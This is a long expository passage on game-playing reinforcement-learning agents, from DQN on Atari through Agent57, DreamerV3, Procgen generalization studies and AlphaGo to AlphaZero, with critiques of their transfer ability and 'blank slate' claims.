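DQN was the best method on six of the seven games, and its average score was higher than those of the earlier learning methods on all seven. Mnih and colleagues also compared DQN's highest score in a single play of each game with that of an evolutionary method, which bred networks that always played a game in exactly the same way. The evolutionary method won only in Space Invaders, by 1,720 to 1,075.

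For the 2015 version, DeepMind used a larger network, tested it on 49 games and compared its scores with those of a professional games tester. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, DQN outscored previous machine-learning methods on 43 of the 49 games and exceeded 75% of the tester's level on more than half. In Breakout, it dug a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back. Nobody had programmed this trick, and DQN learned it even though the big gain comes well after the digging.

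DQN scored above 75% of the human level on 29 of the 49 games, according to *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2016). Even 75% is a lenient threshold for human level, yet people often repeat that DQN reached human level on all 49. Research papers usually qualify the claim, but the qualifier tends to get lost in retelling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) says DQN reached human level on "many games", and Machado and colleagues say it did so on "a large fraction" of them.

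The best-known failure is Montezuma's Revenge, in which DQN scored zero. The player explores an underground maze and has to complete a long series of correct moves before earning anything. If reaching the first reward took just ten specific choices in a row, each from 18 actions, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Until then, every target is a reward of zero plus a discounted estimate of future rewards the network has never received, so it has nothing to learn from. A person who sees a key on the screen can guess that it is worth fetching, but DQN had no such prior knowledge and had to rely on random moves to find rewards.

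### What was general and what was not

DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game, which mattered more than the scores to anyone interested in general intelligence. Engineers had to rework Watson for each new job, while DQN needed almost no human work between games. At least among Atari games, DQN came close to meeting Adams and colleagues' requirement that new tasks should need no reprogramming.

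DeepMind departed from this in small ways. In 2013, choosing an action on every fourth frame made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible because of how often they blink, so Mnih and colleagues used every third frame for that game. In 2015, DeepMind gave each network only the actions that have a distinct effect in its game, and during training ended an episode whenever the player lost a life. Liang and colleagues object that both of these 2015 choices use prior knowledge about particular games, which a test of general competence should exclude.

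A larger qualification is that DeepMind trained a new network from random weights for each game. This produced 49 separate players, and the Pong player used nothing the Breakout player had learned. Each was a narrow system, much as Deep Blue was. The training procedure was general, in the sense that it could produce a competent player for any of these games given enough practice (200 million frames, or more than five weeks of continuous play). I suspect much of the disagreement about DQN arises because people who say it "can play dozens of games" are describing the procedure, while people who call it narrow are usually describing one of the players.

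### A linear learner with hand-designed features

DQN's success on so many games suggested that each network was learning its own useful way of describing the screen. Liang and colleagues tested how much of the success depended on that. They wrote a fixed list of features, the same for every game, and the program learned only how much weight to give each one. It estimated the value of an action as a weighted sum of these features.

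Their features imitate what a convolutional network can easily detect. The simplest kind records whether two colours appear at a certain distance from each other anywhere on the screen, for example a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one. A second kind compares the current screen with the one five frames earlier, which captures movement. Liang and colleagues also grouped neighbouring pixels of one colour into blobs, since an object in an Atari game is often a patch of a single colour. The full list has about 115 million features, but only a small fraction ever occur. In Pong, the average margin of victory was 10.9 points with features from a single screen, 18.9 with movement and 20.1 with blobs.

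Liang and colleagues trained this learner 24 times on each of the 49 games, for as many frames as DQN. The middle run beat DQN's published score on 21 games, and the best run did so on 32. The middle run passed the 75% mark on 20 games, while DQN passed it on 29. They conclude that their method is competitive but probably slightly worse overall. On Montezuma's Revenge, their method averaged 778 points, though scores varied greatly between runs. DQN did much better at Breakout and at many shooting games, where it helps to take in the whole screen or predict where things are going.

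The comparison can't be exact, partly because of how DeepMind had tested DQN. It trained one network per game, so nobody could tell a typical result from a lucky one. It also measured performance every 4 million frames and reported the score of the best set of weights, which hides any later collapse. Liang and colleagues saw such collapses in their own learner, whose score in Up 'n Down often climbed steadily, then fell sharply and never recovered. The earlier methods that DQN beat on 43 games had trained on far less data, so part of DQN's lead may have come from extra training.

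This somewhat weakens DQN as evidence for general intelligence. Much of its performance seems to come from assumptions suited to Atari graphics that people built into the network's structure, and less from anything special it learned about each game. But the hand-designed features work only because Atari screens are so simple. A list of coloured blobs wouldn't be enough to recognise a terrier in a photograph, whereas convolutional networks handled both Atari screens and photographs. Liang and colleagues call the combination of deep networks and reinforcement learning promising, and say they don't mean to diminish it.

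### All 57 games

By 2019 the best agents beat the human benchmark on 51 or 52 of the 57 games then in standard use, and often failed completely on the rest. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the benchmark on all 57, with the same settings for every game.

Agent57 explores more purposefully than DQN. It gives itself an extra reward for reaching situations that are new, either within the current game or over the whole of training:

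$$r = r_{\text{game}} + \beta \, r_{\text{novelty}}$$

The agent is trained only on the score when $\beta$ is zero, and a higher $\beta$ makes it seek novelty more. Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, each with its own $\beta$ and discount factor, and a separate part of the program picks one for the next game based on which have recently scored well. The rewards for novelty let Agent57 start learning in Montezuma's Revenge long before it scores its first points.

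The choice of discount factor matters most in Skiing, where the player races downhill and learns only at the end how many gates it missed. A discount factor of 0.99 shrinks a penalty 1,000 steps away to less than a ten-thousandth of its size, while 0.9999, the highest value Agent57 can use, preserves about 90% of it. A fixed high value made an earlier agent unstable across the other games, so being able to choose a value for each game made Agent57 more general.

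Agent57 needed an enormous amount of play. It passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but took 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years at the console's 60 frames a second. A later agent used far fewer frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it scored 262 in Bowling after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 240 after 90 billion. In Alien, however, the later agent scored 41,049 to Agent57's 252,890, so the extra play sometimes helped.

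The meaning of "above human on all 57 games" also depends on the human benchmark in each game. In Skiing, the human score is so good that a perfect run would earn only 108%. In Beam Rider, MuZero, another DeepMind agent, scored 27,469%. MuZero had a higher mean over all the games than Agent57, 5,662% against 4,766%, but did no better than random play in Venture. Badia and colleagues therefore prefer to cap each game's score at 100% before averaging, which gives Agent57 100% and MuZero 89.9%. They acknowledge that the human scores may understate what people can do. They also report the best score reached during training, as DeepMind had in 2015, though they average over six runs. Agent57 still learned each game separately.

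### Beyond Atari

Atari games share many features, such as small screens, a joystick and a running score. An agent tuned for them usually needs considerable expert adjustment before it will work on a different task, such as controlling a simulated robot. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) tried to remove that step. Their agent, DreamerV3, used a single configuration for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, robot control, 3D mazes and the building game Minecraft. They report that it outperformed methods that specialists had designed and tuned for particular domains.

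DQN learns the value of actions without learning how the game works. DreamerV3 also trains a world model, a network that compresses the agent's observations into a short code and predicts the next code and reward for any action. A second network, the actor, chooses actions, and a third, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. The actor and critic train on sequences of up to 16 steps that the world model generates. The critic's estimate accounts for rewards after the sequence ends, much as the best next value does in DQN's target.

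Much of the work went into making one configuration fit very different tasks. Where DQN counted every gain as 1, DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function that is close to a logarithm:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x) \ln(|x| + 1)$$

A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.91, so the larger reward still counts for more without dominating training.

DreamerV3 was the first program to learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft without copying human games or following a graded series of lessons. Collecting a diamond takes a long chain of steps, such as making an iron pickaxe, with few rewards along the way. DQN had failed at the same kind of problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Hafner and colleagues say DreamerV3 finds diamonds reliably, while *TransDreamerV3* (2025) reports that it does so only occasionally and suggests that a weak long-term memory may be the reason.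 Both can be true, because Hafner and colleagues count how many trained agents ever find a diamond, and an agent can do that without finding one in most of its games.

People wrote the learning rules in all of these agents, but in another *Nature* paper of 2025, Oh and colleagues reported a reinforcement-learning rule discovered by a machine. A program had done part of the work that DeepMind's researchers did themselves in 2013, when they chose the Bellman target and the replay memory. Agents still need practice, and people still have to choose the tasks and rewards. In a survey from March 2026, Rawat still describes reinforcement learning as brittle and sensitive to its settings, and says that it needs a lot of data and succeeds only with an accurate simulator. An agent learning an Atari game can practise in the game itself, so its simulator is perfectly accurate, but few tasks outside games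 offer that advantage.

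## Whether the game-playing agents learned anything they could transfer

DQN needed weeks of practice at every game, and nothing it learned from one game helped with the next. Critics concluded that such agents had learned much less than their scores suggested. They criticized the agents on both sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and transfer, which is using knowledge from one task to do better on another. The two usually go together in people, since someone who picks up a new game quickly is probably drawing on years of other experience, but they turned out to be separable in machines.

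### Practice time and changed goals

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) makes the case with Frostbite, one of the games DQN played worst. The player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and landing on a blue floe adds nothing. The player must also avoid geese and bears and reach the finished igloo before time runs out, so good play requires planning several jumps ahead.

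DQN trained on about 924 hours of Frostbite and replayed each stored frame about eight more times. It scored less than 10% of what a professional games tester scored after about two hours of practice. Improved versions soon reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score, but they still learned slowly. The first of them scored below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and 46% after 231 hours.

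Two members of the team also tried the game themselves. After watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, they scored 3,520 and 4,060 points within roughly five minutes of starting, and 7,810 and 6,710 within twenty. The tester averaged 4,335 over 30 games. The team members' test was informal, they knew what they hoped to show, and their scores came from single games. But the gap is hundreds of hours, so a more careful test would hardly change the conclusion.

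Lake and colleagues also listed eleven new goals that a person who knows Frostbite could adopt at once. The player might try to finish as close as possible to 300 points without going over, beat a friend by only a little, or touch every floe exactly once. DQN can't switch goals this way, because its outputs only estimate future points. Values of 2.0 for a jump to the left and 3.0 for a jump to the right can't be used to tell which jump leads to an untouched floe. Reversing DQN's choices wouldn't necessarily produce the lowest possible score either, since each estimate assumes good play afterwards. Knowledge of how the floes move and what kills the player would help with all eleven goals. Lake and colleagues think that people learn this kind of model, and that DQN mostly learns which patterns on the screen go with high scores.

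### Small changes to Breakout

They also predicted that changing the colour or appearance of the objects would ruin DQN's play unless it trained again. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), at the Californian AI company Vicarious, tested much the same idea in *Schema Networks*. They used A3C, a DeepMind successor to DQN that learns from many copies of a game at once. After training A3C on ordinary Breakout, they had it play altered versions with no further training. In one version, the paddle was a few pixels higher. Another had a wall in the middle of the screen, which the player had to aim around. In a third, the target bricks reappeared somewhere else after every hit. The last had no bricks, just three balls to keep in the air.

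Their own system, the schema network, learns rules about causes, such as that if the ball is touching a brick, the player gets a point at the next step. Each rule lists conditions that must all hold, and an event happens if any one of its rules is satisfied. The program adds rules one at a time, accepting only those that make no false predictions on the data so far. To choose a move, it finds the earliest reward that seems reachable and works backwards through the rules to the actions that would produce it. Since the rules are about objects and their neighbours, they remain true when someone moves the paddle.

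The average scores were:

| Version | A3C, screen only | A3C, screen and labelled objects | Schema network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle raised | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Moving target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The schema network averaged 36.33 on the ordinary game, so raising the paddle did not hurt its score. But it never had to interpret the screen, because it received a list of objects in which every pixel already had a label such as brick, paddle, wall or ball. It also relied on the game having no randomness. These tests covered only versions of Breakout, whereas DQN had learned 49 games from their screens.

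In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, a later paper from Vicarious, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) write that the more a learner assumes about its problems, the more easily it learns, but the fewer problems it can solve. They think building AGI means finding assumptions strong enough to make learning fast but weak enough to cover whatever people are good at. The schema network's assumptions were clearly strong enough for Breakout, but these results can't show whether they were weak enough for much else.

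### Whether the agent had a concept of a wall

The caption on a popular video of DeepMind's system playing Breakout claimed that the system "realizes" that tunnelling through the wall is the best technique. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) argued in *Deep Learning* that it had no real understanding of a tunnel or a wall and had only learned what to do in particular, heavily practised situations. His main evidence was A3C's poor scores on the altered versions of Breakout. He compared the caption to what animal psychologists call overattribution, crediting an animal with more understanding than it has.

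The evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. A3C is not the program that dug the tunnel, and here it had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN had for each Atari game. Kansky and colleagues don't report how well it played ordinary Breakout after this training, so its low scores might partly reflect that it never learned to play well. The scores also varied a lot. The average of 0.60 for the raised paddle has a standard deviation of 20, even though it includes only the best two of five training attempts.

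Another of their experiments is harder to dismiss. They trained both systems, until neither was improving, on a version of the game in which hitting a brick gained or lost a point depending on its colour. The two kinds of brick were mixed during training, but in the test all the bricks worth a point were on one side. The schema network aimed for that side and averaged 5.77. A3C showed no preference and averaged 1.55 at best.

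The middle column of the table raises a different problem for Marcus. That version of A3C received labels marking the walls, bricks, ball and paddle, yet it scored only 8.00 with a wall in the middle, so failing the test doesn't show that an agent can't tell a wall from the rest of the picture. Marcus probably takes having a concept of a wall to mean being able to use it in new arrangements. In that sense this agent lacked one, and he is right that the caption went too far. But if having the concept only means that something inside the network responds to walls wherever they appear, someone would have to examine the network, because game scores can't show that.

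It also isn't surprising that A3C failed to learn the more useful concept. In ordinary Breakout the paddle is always at the same height, so "the bright strip near the bottom" works as well as "the thing the joystick moves". It is a shortcut, like the grass behind the dogs. Marcus claimed more broadly that deep learning "thus far" had limited capacity for transfer. Judging that claim requires results from training varied enough to make the shortcut useless.

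### New levels of the same game

Researchers at OpenAI ran that experiment. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a simple game called CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train an agent on a fixed number of them and test it on others it had never met. They tried this with the small network DeepMind had used in 2015 and with a deeper one. The only reward is the coin, so the scores are in effect the percentage of levels completed:

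| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels of CoinRun nearly mastered them but failed a third of new levels. The gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew, and the deeper network needed far fewer levels to close it. Agents needed more varied training in other games. In a maze game, agents trained on 8,000 mazes solved 98% of those but only 83% of new ones, and the difference disappeared at around 128,000 training mazes.

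The next year the group extended the experiment to 16 games, called Procgen. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The researchers also trained agents on the same levels in the same order every time, as in Atari games. In most games these agents got through the first several levels and seemed to be making good progress, but when the levels came in a random order, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

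An agent can do well at Atari by learning a few sequences of screens, and the scores don't distinguish that from learning the game. This is probably the most damaging result for anyone who treats Atari scores as evidence of general ability, because it means that *human-level* play on a fixed game is compatible with very little understanding of it. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a report on a Procgen competition, calls it a significant flaw that the Atari collection doesn't require agents to generalize in any meaningful way. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still describes significant gaps between standard agents' performance on familiar and new levels in all 16 Procgen games.

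But the same experiments count against the idea that these methods can only memorize. When trained on enough different levels, ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents could handle levels they had never seen, without being given a concept of an obstacle. Larger networks generalized better and learned from less experience, while the small network from 2015 almost completely failed to train on Procgen. Some of the failures critics saw in 2016 and 2017 must therefore have come from small networks and training with too little variety. However, people don't need thousands of levels to manage the next one, and a new level of the same game is a modest kind of transfer because the rules and controls stay the same.

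### What people bring to a new game

The most common objection to the Frostbite comparison is that it was unfair. A reviewer told Lake and colleagues that people and DQN weren't really doing the same task, since a person comes to the game after years of related problems and DQN starts with nothing. The researchers agreed, and said this restated their own point. People never start from scratch, so a machine needs a way to acquire and use prior knowledge if it is to learn as people do.

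In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play. They built a game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. They then redrew it in ways that hid familiar cues without changing the underlying game. They recruited 120 people for each version and did not tell them the goal.

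| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

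In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. Once the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the last version, people wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25.

Dubey and colleagues gave a reinforcement-learning agent similar versions of a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what the objects were, or where they were, made no significant difference to the agent. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many actions. They attribute this to the agent's convolutional filters, which treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. This was the only prior knowledge its designers had built in.

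The reviewer had a point that much of people's speed comes from familiarity, but familiarity doesn't seem to account for the whole gap. In another small game, people made roughly 3,000 key presses a minute, so twenty minutes of play comes to about 60,000. The agent needed about 4 million actions to finish that small game, which was much easier than the one people played with the cues hidden. The comparison is rough, partly because many people quit the hardest version, and those who stayed still knew about gravity and arrow keys. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they themselves struggled to finish the game, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

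Prior knowledge can also make people play worse. In one small game with a robot and a princess, people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A player that moved at random found rewards hidden elsewhere and collected almost four times as much.

### Two hours of practice per game

Record-setting agents such as Agent57 used more and more practice, up to 52.7 years of continuous play according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021). Other researchers limited the agent to about two hours of practice per game, the same amount the human tester had.

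With that limit, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu et al., 2021) reported an average of 194.3% of the human score over 26 games, and a median of 109.0%. DQN's figures for the same games were 220% and 96%, after 500 times as much play. The paper's agent, EfficientZero, learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead before choosing a move. Learning a model from rewards alone is slow, because a reward is a single number and is often zero. EfficientZero therefore also predicts its own internal description of the next screen, and adjusts its weights to bring that prediction closer to the description it computes when the screen arrives. Each description contains at least a few hundred numbers, so every step provides far more to learn from. Without this prediction training, the average fell to 88% and the median to 34%.

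The averages hide wide variation between games. Breakout and Demon Attack together account for about two fifths of the total, and EfficientZero beat the human score in only 14 of the 26 games. In Frostbite it scored 296, about 7% of the tester's 4,335, while SPR, an earlier method, scored 1,822 (42%) after the same two hours. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) presents a later agent that roughly matched in two hours what DQN had achieved in 256. The paper adds that no agent had yet reached human level on all 26 games without far more data, and that the 29 other games in its tests are significantly harder.

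Lake and colleagues were therefore right that the agents of 2016 learned extremely slowly, but deep reinforcement learning did not stay that slow. EfficientZero also complicates their explanation of why people learn quickly, because it learned many games in two hours of play each without using anything learned from earlier ones. It made no progress on transfer, though, since it started with a new network for every game, as DQN had.

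### Training on many tasks at once

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent was a direct attempt at transfer. DeepMind trained it in XLand, a simulated 3D world introduced in the company's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Each task combines a game, which sets the goal, with a landscape and sometimes other players. A program generates the combinations, so the supply of tasks is practically endless. Some tasks require experimenting, while others require using tools or dividing up the work.

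The agent attempts each task several times in a row and keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, so it benefits from learning how to learn. Suppose the reward is behind one of two doors, and the rewarded door changes between tasks but not between attempts. A policy that always opens the left door averages 2.5 rewards in five attempts. A policy that tries the left door once and remembers the result averages 4.5, so training on many such tasks favours the second policy. When the agent later meets a new pair of doors, it can find the rewarded door without any change to its weights, much as language models learn in context.

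*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) claims that its agent adapts to new tasks about as fast as people do, in minutes rather than weeks. If so, this answers much of the original objection. The agent reuses what it learned on earlier tasks, and because each task has its own goal, it can also change goals without retraining. It still needs long practice, but that practice now comes before the new task, as it does for people.

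However, XLand's tasks all take place in the same kind of world, whereas a person can go from playing Frostbite to playing chess. Doing well on new XLand tasks is more impressive than doing well on new CoinRun levels, but in both cases the same generator produces the training and test material. A harder test would use games unlike any the agent had practised, which is the idea behind ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark of unfamiliar games.

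## Go, chess and competitive video games, 2016 to 2019

DQN chose each move based on the last four screens, without working out what might follow. Playing chess or Go well takes planning, and for decades chess and Go programs had searched through possible moves and replies. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with deep networks and beat one of the best Go players in the world. Its successors learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without using any human games, and DeepMind presented them as a step towards a program that could master any game.

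### Why Go resisted search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of the opponent's connected stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and the whole group then comes off the board.

A computer could in principle play perfectly by following every sequence of moves to the end. If a player has about $b$ legal moves per turn and a game lasts about $d$ moves, there are roughly $b^d$ sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives $b$ as 35 and $d$ as 80 for chess, and $b$ as 250 and $d$ as 150 for Go. These values give more than $10^{123}$ sequences in chess and more than $10^{359}$ in Go.

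Go took much longer than chess partly because its positions are harder to score. The number of possibilities can't be the whole explanation, since no computer can search them all in either game. Deep Blue looked a limited number of moves ahead and then scored the position with a formula written by people, based on things like the pieces each side had left. In Go all the stones are alike, and a group's survival may depend on a stone on the far side of the board, so most researchers thought they couldn't write a good scoring formula for it.

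Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, estimates the value of a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and averaging the results. It spends more time on the moves that have done well. Go programs using this method reached strong amateur level, but according to Plaat they then stayed at about that level for years. Experts thought a program of grandmaster strength was at least a decade away.

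### AlphaGo's networks and search

AlphaGo treats the board as a picture of 19 by 19 pixels and applies convolutional networks to it. Its policy network gives a probability for every legal move. Silver and colleagues first trained this network to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It correctly predicted 57.0% of the moves in positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. They then trained a copy by having it play older versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

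A second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. When trained on complete human games, it did badly on new ones, with a squared error of 0.37, compared with 0.19 on the training games. Successive positions differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could take another shortcut and memorise how each game ended without learning to judge positions. Silver and colleagues removed this shortcut with more varied data. They had AlphaGo play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

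The tree search uses both networks. It runs thousands of simulations from the current position, and at each step of a simulation it follows the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c \, P(a) \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions that simulations have reached through move $a$, and $P(a)$ is the policy network's probability for that move. The search has tried the move $n(a)$ times, out of $N$ tries across all moves in the position, and the constant $c$ controls how much the search explores.

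Suppose $N$ is 100 and $c$ is 1.5. Move A has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.3 and 60 visits, so its score is 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 10/61, or about 0.57. Move B has an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.4 and only 10 visits, so its score is 0.45 + 1.5 × 0.4 × 10/11, or about 1.00. The search explores B. If B received the next 40 visits and neither average changed, both moves would score about 0.59, and B would then need better results for the search to keep favoring it.

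When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it with the value network and also plays the game out to the end with a crude but very fast policy. It uses the average of the two results to update $Q$ for every move that led to the position. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. The search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

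AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first time a program had defeated a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1.

### Self-play without human games

AlphaGo had first learned by copying human players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and used no human games. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. For a position $s$, it outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$ between −1 and 1, the expected result for the player to move. The search no longer used fast play-outs and relied on the network alone.

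Training goes round in a loop. The program plays a game against itself and runs a search of 1,600 simulations before each move. It stores every position together with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the proportions in which the search visited the moves, and $z$, the eventual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss). Gradient descent then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

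The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities for the moves equal the proportions of the search's visits to them. If the network gave two moves a probability of 0.5 each, and the search put 80% of its visits on one and 20% on the other, the term is 0.69. It would fall to 0.50 if the network gave them 0.8 and 0.2. The last term discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting.

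The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Training the network to imitate the search therefore improves it, and the next search starts with better suggested moves and evaluations. The actual results of games correct the evaluations, which could become arbitrarily inaccurate if the network learned only from its own output.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It ran on four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while the older program used 48. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught one played better Go within its first day of training. DeepMind (2017) said the new program was stronger because it was not limited by human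 knowledge.

AlphaGo Zero also learned in an unusual order. It found many standard corner sequences and later came to prefer variations that professionals hadn't known, but it was slow to understand ladders, a simple chase across the board that beginners learn early. Its knowledge overlapped with people's but developed differently, which became important when other researchers looked for weaknesses in similar programs.

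### AlphaZero and the match with Stockfish

At the end of 2017 the same group extended the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, which used one algorithm and one type of network for chess, shogi and Go. Nearly all the settings were the same for each game, with exceptions such as the amount of random exploration. During training, 5,000 TPUs generated games and another 64, of a newer kind, adjusted the weights. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016, after four hours of training, equivalent to more than two years of generating games on a single chip. The full chess training took 44 million games.

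AlphaZero's first match with Stockfish drew a lot of criticism. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reports objections from Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, and Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. DeepMind had not used the latest version of Stockfish, and had run it on much less powerful hardware than AlphaZero. Both programs had a fixed minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into how the program decides when to spend extra time. The ten games DeepMind published were all wins for AlphaZero. As chess24 noted, the criticism implied that Stockfish might still have won under fair conditions.

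DeepMind held a longer match for the journal version, published in *Science* as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on as many processor cores as in its own world championship.

| Game | Opponent | Results reported in 2017 | Results reported in 2018 |
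|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% |

AlphaZero also clearly beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of opening moves. These wins answer most of the complaints, but the two programs still ran on different kinds of chip, and nobody can say exactly what equal hardware would be. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero's network evidently made up for the difference by choosing better positions to examine.

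The lead in chess did not last. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's published method, lost the final of the main computer championship to Stockfish, a traditional program, by a single point in early 2019 and by 53 to 47 two years later. By the second match, Stockfish also included a small neural network.

AlphaZero carried over nothing it learned from one game to another, which matters more for general intelligence than its exact score against Stockfish. As with DQN, the training procedure was general, but each player it produced could play only one game. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network from random weights for each game, and the networks had different inputs and outputs. The chess network takes 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers and chooses among 4,672 possible moves, while the shogi network takes 362 grids of 9 by 9 and chooses among 11,259.

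### The dispute over what DeepMind built in

The titles and abstracts of these papers made a stronger claim, that the programs had started "tabula rasa", as blank slates. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they had not. He treats cognition as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for innate algorithms, $r$ for innate ways of representing things, $k$ for innate knowledge and $e$ for experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing in the first three and would owe everything to experience. (Marcus calls AlphaGo and its two successors collectively "AlphaStar", a name DeepMind later gave to a different program.)

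DeepMind's programmers had supplied the rules, the layout of the board, the convolutional filters and the tree search. In AlphaGo Zero they had also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position produces an equivalent one. They left this out of AlphaZero because it is not true of chess, and Marcus points out that making such choices takes human knowledge. He considers DQN closer to a blank slate than these programs, because DeepMind gave it neither the rules of any game nor a search algorithm. He concludes that AlphaGo demonstrates the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with."

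This is partly a dispute about words. The papers did say that the programs knew nothing except the rules, and Silver and colleagues list the other things they supplied, such as the typical length of a game. The claim is fair if "no human knowledge" means no advice on how to play well, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that a general learner worked out Go from nothing. Marcus is right that the conclusion of the AlphaGo Zero paper did little to discourage that reading.

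DeepMind's own measurements support him on the importance of search. On a rating scale where a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning 75% of games, the larger version of AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search, while its network alone scored 3,055, a little below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The network's training also depended on search, which supplied the moves it learned to imitate.

Another result suggests that at least some of the built-in knowledge was unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of the Go board to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero did not, and still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Marcus also argues that the right innate machinery would help with many kinds of problem, but he calls this the weaker half of his argument because nobody had tested it systematically.

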